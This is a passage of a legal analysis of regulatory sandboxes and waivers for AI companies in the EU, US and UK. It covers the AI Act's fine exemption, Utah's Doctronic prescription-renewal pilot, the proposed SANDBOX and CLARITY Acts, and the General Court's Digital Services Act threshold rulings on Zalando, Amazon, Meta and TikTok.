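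The position under the GDPR is less clear. The GDPR and the AI Act have equal rank, so a later, more specific rule would normally prevail. But Article 2(7) of the AI Act provides that the Act does not affect the GDPR, with exceptions for Article 59 and a provision on correcting bias. Article 57(12) is not among the exceptions, though the EU legislature could have added it when it rewrote Article 2(7) in July 2026. The Act's preamble also states that the Act is not intended to affect the powers of data protection authorities.

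A participant could answer that Article 57 requires data protection authorities to take part in projects that use personal data, and that a ban on fines "regarding that law" would lose most of its practical value if it did not cover the GDPR. Both readings are defensible, and only the EU Court of Justice can settle the matter.

The conflict may rarely reach a court. The GDPR lets authorities decide case by case whether to fine, so an authority that advised a participant can choose not to fine it. A dispute is more likely if the authority changes its mind, if an authority in another country takes up the case, or if a law requires a fine for every breach.

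#### Proposed solutions

Genicot and Moraes suggest that the Commission could use the implementing act to limit the exemption to cases where the other law allows it. This would remove the conflict by narrowing the protection, and a participant could object that an implementing act may not take away what the AI Act grants. They also suggest that member states pass laws specifying when their regulators should not fine participants.

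In his own report, Genicot concludes that the competent legislators would have to amend the other laws for the exemption to work. This is the soundest solution but also the slowest. A national parliament can change its own banking or transport law, but only the EU can change the GDPR. Genicot recommends that states also consider experimentation clauses. A sandbox with such clauses would offer real waivers, but these would have to meet the national constitutional conditions for experiments.

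Until a court or a legislature clarifies the rule, a careful participant should ask each authority to confirm in the sandbox plan how it will treat a breach. If the protection turned out to be invalid, the participant could at least argue that officials had created a legitimate expectation. It would still have to pay compensation for any harm. Genicot and Moraes consider it an open question whether following the plan would help a participant show that it was not negligent.

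### The same mistake outside the sandbox

Two companies might each train a hiring tool on CVs that people sent in for other jobs. The first does so inside a sandbox, on the advice of the data protection authority, while the second relies on its own lawyers. If a court later finds the practice unlawful, only the first company has a defence against a fine.

The companies are comparable in light of the GDPR's purpose, since job applicants suffer the same intrusion in both cases, and a fine is a disadvantage. The EU's justification is that the first company disclosed its plans, accepted supervision and followed the authority's advice. It would be unfair for officials to punish a company for following their guidance, and few companies would speak openly in a sandbox if officials did this. The protection is also limited, because the authority can still order the first company to stop, and the applicants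 can still sue it. The exemption therefore probably survives an equality challenge on these facts.

The justification is weaker if the authority turned the second company away from the sandbox for lack of places. It is weaker still if the company followed advice in a published exit report, since it relied on the same official view. The Act also provides for a single online interface where any company can ask for non-binding guidance, but Article 57(12) does not protect companies that follow that guidance. Authorities could reduce the inequality by treating reliance on published guidance as a reason to lower or waive a fine, which many regulators can do without a change in the law.

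Proving that the exemption was unlawful would not spare the second company its fine, because EU courts do not let anyone claim equal treatment on the basis of an unlawful benefit to somebody else. The first company might then be fined too.

### Shopping for a lenient sandbox

The Act does not require companies to apply to a sandbox in their home country. Ahern warns that national authorities may interpret the Act differently and that companies could respond with "sandbox arbitrage", choosing the sandbox that suits them best. The European Parliamentary Research Service sees the same risk, partly because some authorities will have far more staff and money than others. Ahern also notes that states hope an early sandbox will attract AI businesses and give their own companies a head start, which gives them a motive to be generous.

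Under mutual recognition, participation in one country's sandbox must have the same legal effects throughout the EU, so a favourable exit report from a lenient authority would also count in a stricter country. The protection from fines may apply across borders too, although a data protection authority that had no part in the project would have good reason to resist this. The risk is limited because an exit report does not prove that a system complies, and every market surveillance authority can still act against a dangerous system on its own market.

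This is still a prediction, because most of the sandboxes that the Act requires have not opened and nobody can measure how companies choose between them. Equal treatment law would also do little for a company whose own authority was stricter. The principle mainly requires each authority to be consistent in its own decisions, as with German states that decide differently on drone permits.

Common rules are therefore the main remedy, and Article 58 provides for an implementing act to prevent fragmentation. In comments on the draft act, the EDPS (2026) described its objective as common rules for all Article 57 sandboxes. But Article 58 also requires the act to leave national authorities as much flexibility as possible, which conflicts with common rules whenever a state wants looser criteria or shorter procedures. Ahern argues that the Commission and the AI Board, which brings together representatives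 of the member states, should give authorities firm guidance on interpreting the Act, but she does not want a central sandbox.

*The Sandbox Configurator* (2025) proposes a shared framework for technical testing, to encourage cooperation and standardisation across borders. Common tests would make it harder for one authority to accept a level of bias or error that others would reject. They would not resolve disagreements about which companies to admit or what the law means.

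#### The proposed Council Recommendation

On 9 September 2026 the Commission proposed a Council Recommendation on common principles for regulatory sandboxes, alongside a European Innovation Act. In *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, Divissenko (2026) considers the Recommendation a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up and build a shared European innovation culture, though he acknowledges that it looks like a modest exercise in coordination.

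A Council Recommendation does not bind member states, so a rejected applicant could not sue an authority merely for ignoring it. National courts should, however, take recommendations into account when they interpret related law. The binding rules for AI sandboxes will come from the AI Act and its implementing act.

The Recommendation could matter more for sandboxes in other fields. Ahern counts financial sandboxes in about 70% of member states and notes that many have no statutory basis and some have no transparent operating rules. An AI company that wants to offer credit or insurance may need a financial sandbox as well as an AI sandbox. If states followed common principles on admission and publication, competitors could more easily learn what treatment the company had received and apply for the same.

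## Waivers of existing law for AI companies in the United States and the United Kingdom

The EU's AI sandboxes mostly help companies follow the law. Some American officials go further and temporarily exempt particular companies from a rule, and politicians in Washington and London want more officials to have that power. English lawyers objected to this kind of favour three centuries before regulatory sandboxes existed, and Parliament's response still shapes the law in both countries.

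### The dispensing power

Stuart kings claimed the power to suspend an act of Parliament, so that it stopped applying to everyone, and the power to dispense with it, which excused one person and left everyone else bound. Dispensations could be useful, because statutes were rigid and Parliament met irregularly. But James II used them to give army commissions to Catholics, whom the Test Act of 1673 kept out of public office. In *Godden v Hales* (1686) the judges upheld his dispensation for one such officer, after James had dismissed several judges who he feared would rule against him.

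The Bill of Rights of 1689 declared it illegal for the Crown to suspend laws without Parliament's consent. It also condemned the dispensing power, which the Crown had used to exempt people from laws, "as it hath beene assumed and exercised of late", and provided that no future exemption from a statute would be valid unless the statute itself allowed one.

That last provision matters most for AI waivers. Parliament objected to exceptions that the Crown made on its own authority, and kept the right to authorise exceptions itself. A waiver authorised by statute therefore avoids the 1689 objection, though a rival can still complain that it is unfair, secret or arbitrary.

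Courts still apply the rule that only Parliament can suspend a statute. In December 1975 New Zealand's new prime minister, Robert Muldoon, announced that employers could stop paying into a compulsory pension scheme because he would soon have it repealed. In *Fitzgerald v Muldoon* (1976) the chief justice held that he had breached the Bill of Rights, which New Zealand had inherited from England.

The US counterpart is the president's constitutional duty to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed". In *Kendall v. United States* (1838), a postmaster general refused to pay mail contractors the full sum that Congress had ordered, and his lawyers argued that he answered only to the president. The U.S. Supreme Court made him pay, saying that this argument would give the president a dispensing power, for which it found no support in the Constitution.

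### The TikTok letters

The TikTok case is a recent American example of legal relief granted without a statute. A 2024 law barred app stores and hosting companies from serving the app after 19 January 2025 unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold it. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law two days before the deadline. President Trump took office on 20 January and ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days, then renewed the pause several times. The law allowed one 90-day extension, but according to Brookings' *The TikTok ban that wasn't*, only if the president certified to Congress that a sale was under way.

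*Letter to Trump on TikTok Deadline*, from Senator Markey's office, puts the potential liability of companies that served TikTok at up to $850 billion, which matches the statutory maximum of $5,000 for each of about 170 million American users. Attorney General Pam Bondi therefore wrote to Apple, Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and others to reassure them. Apple and Google put TikTok back in their app stores on 13 February, according to Engadget's *the letters that let Apple and Google ignore the TikTok ban* (2025).

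The letters became public in July 2025 through freedom of information lawsuits. In them, Bondi told the companies that they could lawfully violate the statute, according to Savage's New York Times report *Trump Claims Sweeping Power to Nullify Laws, Letters on TikTok Ban Show*. She argued that the law had to give way because an abrupt shutdown would interfere with the president's national security and foreign affairs duties. She also claimed that, as head of the government's litigation, she could give up its claims in advance, and in some letters she did so, "irrevocably relinquishing" them. The law professor Steve Vladeck calls this a "dispensing power", according to Techdirt's *Don’t Worry About That Pesky Law Congress Passed*.

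Rozenshtein (2025), another law professor, rejects both arguments in *The Government's Astonishing Constitutional Claims on TikTok*. He argues that Congress has its own constitutional power to regulate foreign commerce, and that the main precedent for overriding Congress in foreign affairs covers only the president's recognition of foreign borders. Bondi said the statute should be "properly read" to contain an exception, but Rozenshtein replies that judges read exceptions into a statute only when it is ambiguous, and this one is not. He also thinks the promises would probably not bind a later administration.

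The government's best defence is enforcement discretion. No government can prosecute every violation, and in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) the U.S. Supreme Court held that judges generally cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce. The Court left open whether judges could review a policy so extreme that the agency abandons its statutory duty. Declining to prosecute a past violation also differs from telling named companies in advance that they may break a law, and Bondi went further by saying that there was no violation.

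The companies' protection, worth up to $850 billion, is weak. The government generally has five years to seek civil penalties, so the next administration could sue over services provided in 2025. The companies would have a respectable argument that punishing them for conduct the attorney general had called lawful denies them due process. Executive Functions' *Corporate Responsibility and Non-Enforcement of the TikTok Ban* asks whether their lawyers tested her claims before relying on them, and a court might ask the same. A joint venture took over TikTok's American app in January 2026, which removed the need for new promises but not any liability for earlier services.

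If a president excused one AI developer from a statutory safety test by promising not to enforce it, a rival that had paid for the test would struggle to get a court to intervene. Rivals can often sue when an agency formally lifts a restriction on their competitors. The U.S. Supreme Court allowed such a suit in 1970, when data-processing firms challenged a ruling that let banks enter their business. But under *Heckler*, courts presume that they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce, so the less lawful kind of relief may be harder to challenge than a formal waiver.

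### Utah's agreement with Doctronic

Utah's officials have statutory authority to grant waivers. In 2024 the legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and let it enter "regulatory mitigation" agreements, which adjust or set aside a state requirement for one company for a limited time. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the head of the agency that regulates the field must also sign.

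JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process* lists early agreements with ElizaChat, which made a mental health app for teenagers, and Dentacor, which helps to diagnose dental conditions. The best-known agreement is with Doctronic, whose chatbot gives health information and connects users to doctors. The agreement lets Doctronic's AI renew prescriptions that a clinician has already written. The parties signed it in October 2025, although the published text, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), still has "draft" in its title.

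- **Relief.** For 12 months the state's licensing division takes no action against Doctronic for unlawful conduct, which includes practising without a licence, when its AI authorises a renewal. The agreement also relaxes parts of the telehealth statute and protects clinicians whose only role is to be the named prescriber.
- **Scope.** The AI may renew only medicines on an attached list, for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start or change a treatment.
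- **Reporting.** Doctronic sends the office monthly figures on renewals granted and refused, how often doctors agreed with the AI, and complaints.
- **Liability.** Patients keep every right to sue, and Doctronic must cover any claims against the state that arise from its work. Privacy, cybersecurity and disclosure laws still apply in full.
- **Ending.** Either side may end the agreement at any time and for any reason. Doctronic could request one extension of up to 12 months.

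The office now says it may grant two such extensions, so a pilot could last up to three years. Doctronic's first term ran until October 2026, and continuing after that required a new decision.

The relief covers a licensing requirement that is in a statute, not only in an agency's rules. The agency is therefore promising not to enforce an act of the legislature, as Bondi did. Utah's legislature, however, gave officials the power to make this promise and set limits on its length and conditions.

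#### The Medical Licensing Board's objection

Doctronic has to go through three phases of decreasing oversight by doctors. In the first, a doctor approves every prescription renewal before it goes to a pharmacy. In the second, doctors review renewals soon after the AI issues them. In the third, they check only a random sample.

Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program* (2026) reports that on 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's Medical Licensing Board urged the state to suspend the pilot, which had been running since January. They worried that the AI would authorise refills without enough clinical oversight. The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) points out that the pilot was still in its first phase, with a doctor approving every renewal. It adds that the board's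 role is advisory, and criticises its members for acting outside a public meeting.

The state's answer was correct for the first phase but not for the later ones, which were the board's main concern. Officials later tightened the terms. Doctronic originally had to complete 250 renewals in total before moving to the second phase, but must now complete 250 within each group of medicines. The office also removed two drugs from the list. Early data from the State of Utah indicated that doctors agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other, which is encouraging, but an independent evaluation had only just begun.

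#### What a rival could object to

Utah handles the complaint about privileged access fairly well. It publishes the signed agreements, any company with a qualifying product can apply, and two of Doctronic's competitors, August AI and Legion Health, have since obtained their own refill pilots. Doctronic may not mention its agreement in advertising without permission, which limits the kind of signal to investors that the British financial sandbox seems to have sent. But Doctronic's pilot was the first of its kind in the country, so press coverage probably gave it much of the same benefit.

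The three companies' lists of approved medicines still range from about 20 to about 200, although the firms do similar work. A company with a short list could bring a class-of-one claim, but it would probably lose because the office has wide discretion and the firms may treat different conditions.

### The federal SANDBOX Act

The *SANDBOX Act*, a bill that Senator Ted Cruz introduced in September 2025, would create a similar programme for federal rules. The director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, who advises the president on science, would run it. A company could ask for relief from almost any agency rule or guidance that affects an AI product or a production method that uses AI.

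1. The company names the rules it wants waived or modified, and explains the benefits, the risks and how it would reduce them.
2. The director sends the application within 14 days to each agency responsible for one of those rules.
3. The agency has 90 days to decide and may ask for one extension of 30 days. It weighs the benefits against three kinds of risk: to health and safety, of economic damage, and of unfair or deceptive practices.
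4. If the agency misses the deadline, the director must presume that it does not object and may proceed.
5. If the agency refuses, it must give reasons. The company can appeal to the director, who has 60 days to decide and can grant the waiver despite the refusal.
6. The company signs an agreement with the director and the agency. It must report any harmful incident within 72 hours.

A waiver would last two years. The company could renew it up to four times, for a total of ten years, and the director would have to approve each renewal unless circumstances had materially changed or the company had broken the agreement. The programme would end after 12 years.

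If an agency never issued a decision, consumers would lose protections as well as the chance of a refusal. The company's agreement must contain terms to reduce the risks that the agency described in its decision, and the company must warn consumers about those risks. Without a decision, no such risks would be on record, and the company could end up with the fewest conditions because nobody had examined its product.

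The list of risks is also narrow. "Economic damage" means tangible, physical harm to a consumer's property or assets, and the list does not include effects on competitors. An agency could therefore hardly refuse a waiver because it would give one AI developer a long head start over another.

The bill helps rivals more when the director initiates a waiver. The director may apply for one and, if it is granted, must publish it so that anyone can apply to use it. This resembles the open admission that works best in financial sandboxes. When a company requests a waiver for itself, others gain no right to apply to use it, although the company must publicly disclose that it is taking part and the director must name it in an annual report to Congress.

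### AI Innovation Labs in the CLARITY Act

A second federal proposal appeared in a cryptocurrency bill, the U.S. Senate's *Digital Asset Market Clarity Act* (CLARITY Act). Section 10509 would make six financial regulators, including the Federal Reserve and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, set up "AI Innovation Labs". The section came from a separate House bill, the *Unleashing AI Innovation in Financial Services Act* (2025), whose stated purpose was to let firms experiment "without expectation of enforcement actions". The House Financial Services Committee passed an amended version in June 2026, according to Americans for Financial Reform's *AI Sandbox or Quicksand* (2026).

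A bank or other regulated firm would ask its regulator to waive or modify a regulation, and propose another way of complying with it. The regulator would have to approve the plan if the firm showed that the plan more likely than not met the standards. The regulator could then enforce the regulation only in the way the plan set out, and the other financial regulators generally could not enforce it at all. Regulators could still act against fraud, market manipulation and unsafe practices, and could ask a court to stop a project that put consumers in immediate danger.

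The regulator would have 120 days to decide on an application and could extend that by another 120. If it had still not decided, the application would take effect automatically, presumably on the terms the firm had proposed. Even if the regulator refused the application, it could not take enforcement action over the proposed project until 30 days after the refusal.

Section 10509 is unusual for an experiment because it sets a one-year minimum duration but no maximum. The firm proposes an end date, and the regulators must write procedures for extending it. Whether an experiment met Ranchordas's requirement of a fixed and reasonable period would depend on how strictly each regulator used its discretion.

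Annual reports to Congress could not name the participating firms. A bank might never learn that a competitor was running its loan software under different rules, and so would not know to object or apply for the same relief. Another sandbox in the same bill, for the securities and derivatives regulators, admits only firms with at most 25 employees and $10 million in annual revenue. Section 10509 has no such limit, so the largest banks could use it.

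The table compares the three American schemes.

| | Utah agreements | SANDBOX Act | CLARITY Act, section 10509 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | AI office and the responsible regulator | Each responsible agency; OSTP director on appeal | The firm's financial regulator |
| What they can set aside | State statutes and rules | Federal agency rules | Financial regulations |
| If the regulator does not answer | No relief | Director may proceed after 90 days, or 120 with an extension | Automatic approval after 240 days |
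| Longest duration | Three years | Ten years | No maximum |
| What rivals can learn | The signed agreement | Who takes part | Combined findings without names |

Neither federal scheme was law by late 2026. The SANDBOX Act had only reached committee when it was introduced, and the Center for American Progress' *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse* still opposed it in September 2026. CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026) reported that the CLARITY Act failed to advance on 15 September. The vote was 49 to 50, and the bill needed 60 votes. EconoTimes' *Lummis Frames CLARITY Act Dispute Around Crypto Contract Terms* (2026) noted in November that senators had not voted on final passage. Both bills lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends in January 2027, though their sponsors could introduce them again.

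### Would the waivers survive in court?

#### Delegation

Congress may let officials make such decisions if it gives them an "intelligible principle" to follow. The U.S. Supreme Court reaffirmed this lenient test in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), and both bills probably meet it because they specify what officials should weigh.

A challenge to a particular waiver is more promising. Federal agencies must normally give reasons for their actions, and a waiver granted through silence comes with none. The SANDBOX Act lists four kinds of decision that courts can review, including an agency's recorded decision and the renewal of a waiver, but it omits first waivers granted through silence. A rival could argue that the director's own decision to proceed is reviewable under the general law. Congress could remove the doubt by adding these waivers to the list.

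#### Clinton v. City of New York

The Line Item Veto Act of 1996 let the president sign a bill into law and then cancel individual spending items and tax benefits that went to 100 or fewer beneficiaries. The U.S. Supreme Court struck it down by six votes to three in *Clinton v. City of New York* (1998). The Court held that a president who cancelled part of a statute was in effect amending it alone, when the Constitution requires both houses of Congress to pass a law and present it to the president.

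A waiver for one AI company resembles a line-item cancellation, but there are good reasons to distinguish the two. The president had to cancel an item within five days of signing, so he was rejecting a choice that Congress had just made. Under the SANDBOX Act, officials would respond to facts about a product that may not have existed when an agency wrote its rule. The rule would still apply to everyone else, and the bill covers agency rules, not statutes.

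That last distinction is not entirely clear, because the bill also covers rules that Congress expressly ordered an agency to make. An official could therefore waive, for one company, a protection that Congress required. Lower courts have nevertheless accepted broader waiver powers. In *Defenders of Wildlife v. Chertoff* (2007), a federal judge upheld the homeland security secretary's power to waive whole statutes in order to build border fences, reasoning that the statutes otherwise kept their full legal force.

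The SANDBOX Act would not let officials make a statutory waiver permanent for everyone, a power to which *Clinton* would be a serious obstacle. Instead, the director would send Congress an annual list of rules to repeal or amend, and Congress would vote under a fast procedure with only two hours of debate in the House. The public might object to the speed, but both houses would still have to pass the change and send it to the president.

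#### State bans on special laws

The federal Constitution contains no general ban on laws for particular companies, but most state constitutions restrict them. These restrictions date largely from the nineteenth century, when legislatures spent much of their time granting charters and privileges to favoured businesses. Utah's constitution forbids private or special laws where a general law can apply.

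The Doctronic agreement probably does not breach that clause. The legislature passed a general law open to any company with a suitable product, and officials applied it to one applicant. The result could differ if the legislature excused Doctronic by name, or described the beneficiary so narrowly that no other company could qualify. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court treats a class with one member as unconstitutional if others are unlikely to join it.

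Utah's constitution also requires general laws to operate uniformly, and state courts have sometimes applied this requirement more strictly than federal courts apply rational-basis review. Another clause forbids the legislature to grant any privilege irrevocably, which is a good reason for the state to keep its right to end an agreement at any time.

Some states have also kept a version of the rule of 1689. The Texas constitution allows only the legislature to suspend laws, and the state's courts have read this to mean that the legislature cannot delegate the power. Texas now has an AI sandbox in which a state department can exempt companies from some state requirements for up to 36 months. A competitor could argue that the department is suspending laws. The state would answer that the legislature wrote the exception and the department only decides who qualifies. The state has the stronger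 argument if the criteria are precise.

### The case for and against federal waivers

Cruz argues that entrepreneurs need "room to breathe, build, and compete" within limits that protect safety, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz*. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser who would run the programme, told senators that innovators need clear and certain rules, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Unveils SANDBOX Act to Ease Federal AI Rules*. The deadlines address a real problem, because an agency can defeat an application by not answering it, and a start-up may run out of money while it waits.

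Consumer groups see the same provisions as the main danger. Public Citizen objects to the automatic grants and to the director's power to override an agency, and expects the programme to pressure Congress to repeal safeguards permanently. In a letter about the CLARITY Act clause, reproduced in Americans for Financial Reform's *Letters to Congress* (2026), 78 organisations say that the labs would let financial firms deploy AI without supervision or enforcement. That overstates the clause, which leaves regulators some powers but substantially restricts enforcement. The groups accept AI in finance but want companies to keep following existing rules, according to PYMNTS's *Coalition Opposes AI Sandbox Proposal in CLARITY Act* (2026). In September the American Civil Liberties Union and others sent another letter, described in the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Coalition Urges Senate Not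 to Let Companies Waive Financial Regulations for AI* (2026).

The critics have the better argument on whether an agency's silence should count as approval. A legislature worried about delay could let an applicant ask a court to order a decision, or require the agency to explain the delay to Congress. Either would put pressure on the agency without giving a company a waiver that nobody had reviewed. The sponsors have a stronger case for allowing appeals, because an agency may protect its own rules out of habit. But their bill sends appeals to an official whose programme exists to promote AI development.

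The critics mostly speak for consumers rather than competitors. Nabil (2024), who favours sandboxes, finds in *Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Sandboxes* that many American sandboxes have struggled to attract a steady stream of applicants or bring about wider reform. If few firms apply, the government would learn little that could justify the advantage it gives to those that do.

### The UK's AI Growth Lab

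The British government proposed the AI Growth Lab in October 2025. The Lab would let companies deploy AI products in live markets under close supervision, with temporary changes to the rules that hinder them. techUK's *AI Growth Labs could accelerate AI innovation and deployment* gives planning, clinical care and robotics as the government's main examples. The Lab would cover areas of regulation reserved to the UK government in all four nations, according to *AI Growth Lab*, the consultation page of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

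The UK Parliament can authorise almost any waiver, because no court can strike down its statutes the way the U.S. Supreme Court struck down an act of Congress in *Clinton*. The Bill of Rights of 1689 requires only that Parliament, not ministers, grant the power. Parliament has already granted a similar power in finance, where the Treasury used regulations under a 2023 Act to set up a sandbox for digital securities. The Growth Lab would cover many more industries, and Parliament could not know in advance which laws ministers would want to set aside.

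#### Ministers changing Acts by regulation

Ustaran, Whitehead and Sharif report in *AI Growth Lab* that the consultation also asked whether a successful test would justify "streamlined powers" to make the changes permanent. techUK adds that the government had in mind secondary legislation (regulations that ministers make under powers in an Act), with parliamentary scrutiny.

If those powers extended to Acts of Parliament, British lawyers would call them Henry VIII powers, after the king who obtained authority to legislate by proclamation. Members of Parliament can normally only accept or reject such regulations as a whole. A few companies' experience in a test could therefore lead to a permanent change in the law for everyone, without Parliament being able to amend it.

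Supporters consider this a reasonable trade-off for speed. BILETA (2026), an academic association for law and technology, wants the government to use sandbox evidence to make "streamlined, dynamic secondary legislation". That would also shorten how long participants have an advantage, because a general rule would replace their special one sooner. The case is good for a technical requirement, such as a form that a human has to sign, but much weaker for a safety duty that Parliament debated and chose.

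British courts would offer some protection. In a 2016 case brought by the Public Law Project, a legal charity, the UK Supreme Court ruled that a power in an Act did not allow a minister to deny legal aid to people who failed a residence test. It held that judges should read powers to amend Acts narrowly when their scope is in doubt. Parliament would therefore need to state clearly in any Growth Lab power that ministers may distinguish between companies.

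Once it did, a rival would find it hard to bring a challenge based on unequal treatment alone. In *Gallaher* (2018), the competition authority had repaid one company's fine because of an assurance it should not have given, and others in the same settlement asked for the same treatment. The UK Supreme Court refused, holding that equal treatment is not a separate ground of challenge in English administrative law and that the question is whether the authority acted rationally and lawfully. A British rival therefore has a weaker position than one that can rely on the EU test from *Arcelor*.

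#### Current status

The consultation closed on 7 January 2026. The government plans to legislate for the Lab, and the King's Speech confirmed that it would introduce a Regulating for Growth Bill, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*. In May, *UK businesses to get sandboxes, growth duty expands under regulatory reform bill* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that the bill would create "sandboxing powers" across the economy. The bill would also let departments revise or repeal regulations they consider outdated, according to *UK sets out Bill to speed AI regulation & sandboxes* (Bacudo, 2026).

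*The UK's AI Growth Lab*, by the law firm Howard Kennedy, describes how the UK government has begun to encourage participation in sectors such as legal services. But a company blocked by an Act of Parliament will usually have to wait until Parliament passes the new powers.

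## Size and compute thresholds in EU platform and AI law

The EU's rules for the largest online platforms and the most powerful AI models rely on numerical thresholds rather than individual waivers. Companies above a threshold often call it arbitrary. In 2025 the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, first ruled on that objection under the Digital Services Act (DSA), and much of its reasoning would apply to AI.

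### The 45 million line

The Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 regulation, covers services that carry other people's content, from web hosts to social networks and marketplaces. Its heaviest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly active users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. These companies must assess and reduce "systemic risks" such as the spread of illegal products. They must also pay for independent audits, offer recommendations that don't rely on profiling, publish an archive of the advertisements they show, give researchers access to data, and pay the European Commission a supervisory fee.

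Platforms count their own users and publish the totals. Once a platform reaches 45 million users, the Commission must designate it, even if it seems harmless. According to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026), 22 platforms and two search engines were on the list of designated services in December 2025, and WhatsApp was added the next month.

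#### Zalando and the counting problem

Zalando, a German fashion retailer, sells its own stock online and lets other sellers use the same site. Only the second activity makes it a platform, because selling its own goods does not involve hosting other people's information. More than 83 million people used the site each month. Zalando argued that only about 30 million of them counted, a figure it calculated from the value of the other sellers' sales.

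The General Court dismissed Zalando's appeal against its designation (T-348/23) in September 2025. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *The General Court dismisses Zalando's appeal against the designation* (2025), Zalando could not tell which visitors had seen the other sellers' information, so the Commission could count all visitors. For some products, shoppers learned who the seller was only after choosing a size.

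Zalando argued that the DSA breached equal treatment because it prescribes no detailed method for counting users. It complained that some platforms reported visitors and others logged-in customers, so two equally popular platforms could fall on opposite sides of the 45 million-user threshold. The Court rejected the argument. According to the law firm A&L Goodbody's analysis, *Zalando v Commission* (2025), the judges attributed many of the differences to other companies' poor compliance, not to a defect in the DSA. That answer makes sense only if the Commission checks the numbers of companies that report just under 45 million.

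The Court also found no breach of legal certainty. A platform must choose a reliable method that does not underestimate its number of users, even though the Commission has never used its power to prescribe one. On proportionality, the Court held that user numbers were not a manifestly inappropriate measure, because a marketplace of that size can expose a large part of the population to dangerous or illegal products.

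#### Amazon's attack on the threshold

Amazon agreed that its store had more than 45 million users but argued that the threshold itself was unlawful. The General Court rejected this argument in November 2025 in *Amazon EU Sàrl v European Commission* (T-367/23). It held that a legislature with broad discretion breaches equal treatment only if it draws a distinction that is "arbitrary or manifestly inappropriate" for its purpose. This test is easier for a legislature to meet than the wording of *Arcelor*, which required it to show objective criteria.

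Amazon complained both that the DSA treated different services alike and that it treated similar ones differently.

| Amazon's complaint | The Court's answer |
|---|---|
| Marketplaces have the same duties as social networks and search engines, which pose other risks | Marketplaces can also spread illegal products and content |
| Smaller marketplaces escape, although illegal goods are more common there | A large marketplace can expose far more people |
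| A platform that dominates a single country may escape | It is less likely to create a risk for the EU as a whole |
| Online retailers escape | Retailers publish their own information, while a marketplace may not know what its sellers post and has a legal shield from liability for it |

Amazon argued that it checked its sellers carefully, but the Court held that even effective past checks could not rule out future harm while so many people used the store. This answer matters most for thresholds in general because it allows a legislature to classify companies by how much harm they could do, even if they have good safety records.

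Amazon's proportionality argument got further, since the Court accepted that the duties interfered with the company's freedom to conduct a business, but the Court found the interference justified. Amazon had proposed milder alternatives, including a case-by-case assessment of each platform's social and economic effects, or a presumption that a company could rebut, as in the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large technology companies. The Court replied that the existence of a milder alternative does not by itself make a law disproportionate, and that individual assessments would have delayed the duties and taken up staff the Commission needed for supervision.

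Amazon also lost several points for lack of evidence. For example, it did not estimate the cost of changing its computer systems. The judges did not ask why 45 million was a better number than 40 or 50 million, because the lenient test did not require them to. Any threshold treats firms just above and just below it differently, so a challenger has to show that the measure itself is badly chosen.

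#### The appeals

Both companies have appealed to the European Court of Justice. Zalando did so on 13 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Zalando filed appeal before Court of Justice of the European Union*. In its summary of Zalando's six grounds, the news service MLex (2026) mentions legal certainty and the burden of proof but not equal treatment. Tar (2026), in *Amazon appeals EU court ruling upholding most stringent digital law obligations*, reported Amazon's appeal in February.

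The Commission has appealed in the Amazon case too, although it won. MLex's *Amazon ruling over Digital Services Act obligations challenged by EU Commission* (2026) reports that the Commission thinks the judges should not have let Amazon use the case to challenge certain DSA provisions. The Commission had told the General Court that Amazon's real target was the list of duties, which the designation decision did not apply. If the Court of Justice agrees, a company could still challenge the threshold when the Commission designates it, but might have to wait for a decision enforcing a particular duty before challenging that duty. The appeals were still pending in May 2026.

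### The fee rulings: the right method in the wrong document

A week after the Zalando judgment, Meta and TikTok won cases about the supervisory fee (T-55/24 and T-58/24). The fee covers the Commission's cost of supervising the designated services, and each company's share must be proportionate to its number of users.

For the 2023 fee, the Commission took data from two market research companies, Sensor Tower and Similarweb, and applied one counting method to every service. It did not want to rely on the platforms' own figures, because the platforms had used different methods and some had kept their figures confidential. It attached a description of its method to each company's fee decision.

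In *TikTok Technology Ltd v European Commission* (2025), the General Court approved a common method for counting users in principle and accepted that equal treatment was a good reason for having one. It annulled the fee decision because the DSA requires the Commission to set out the detailed method for fees in a delegated act. A delegated act is binding secondary legislation that the Commission adopts after consulting national experts, and that the European Parliament or the Council can block. The Commission had adopted a delegated act on fees, but on user numbers it only listed possible sources of data. By attaching the method to individual decisions instead, the Commission bypassed the experts, the Parliament and the Council.

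The Commission replied that a detailed method in a delegated act might need updating every year and that some of the data were confidential. The Court was not persuaded, partly because the attached method did not contain the confidential data.

TikTok had also complained that the method discriminated between platforms, but the judges did not need to decide this. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2025) describes the same outcome for Facebook and Instagram. The Court found no fault with the obligation to pay, so it kept the annulled decisions in force until the Commission replaced them, for at most 12 months after the judgments became final, and neither company was entitled to an immediate refund. Both rulings are under appeal, so the 12 months have not begun. By March 2026 eleven fee cases were pending, including new ones from Google, Amazon and Zalando.

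A new delegated act would not necessarily satisfy Meta. The Star's *Meta, TikTok win challenge against EU tech fees, forcing regulators to recalculate* (2025) quotes Meta's complaint that companies recording a loss pay nothing, however many users they have, which leaves the others to pay more. This remaining complaint is about equal treatment, and it arises from the DSA itself, which caps each provider's fee at 0.05% of its worldwide net income.

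#### Two objections that need different arguments

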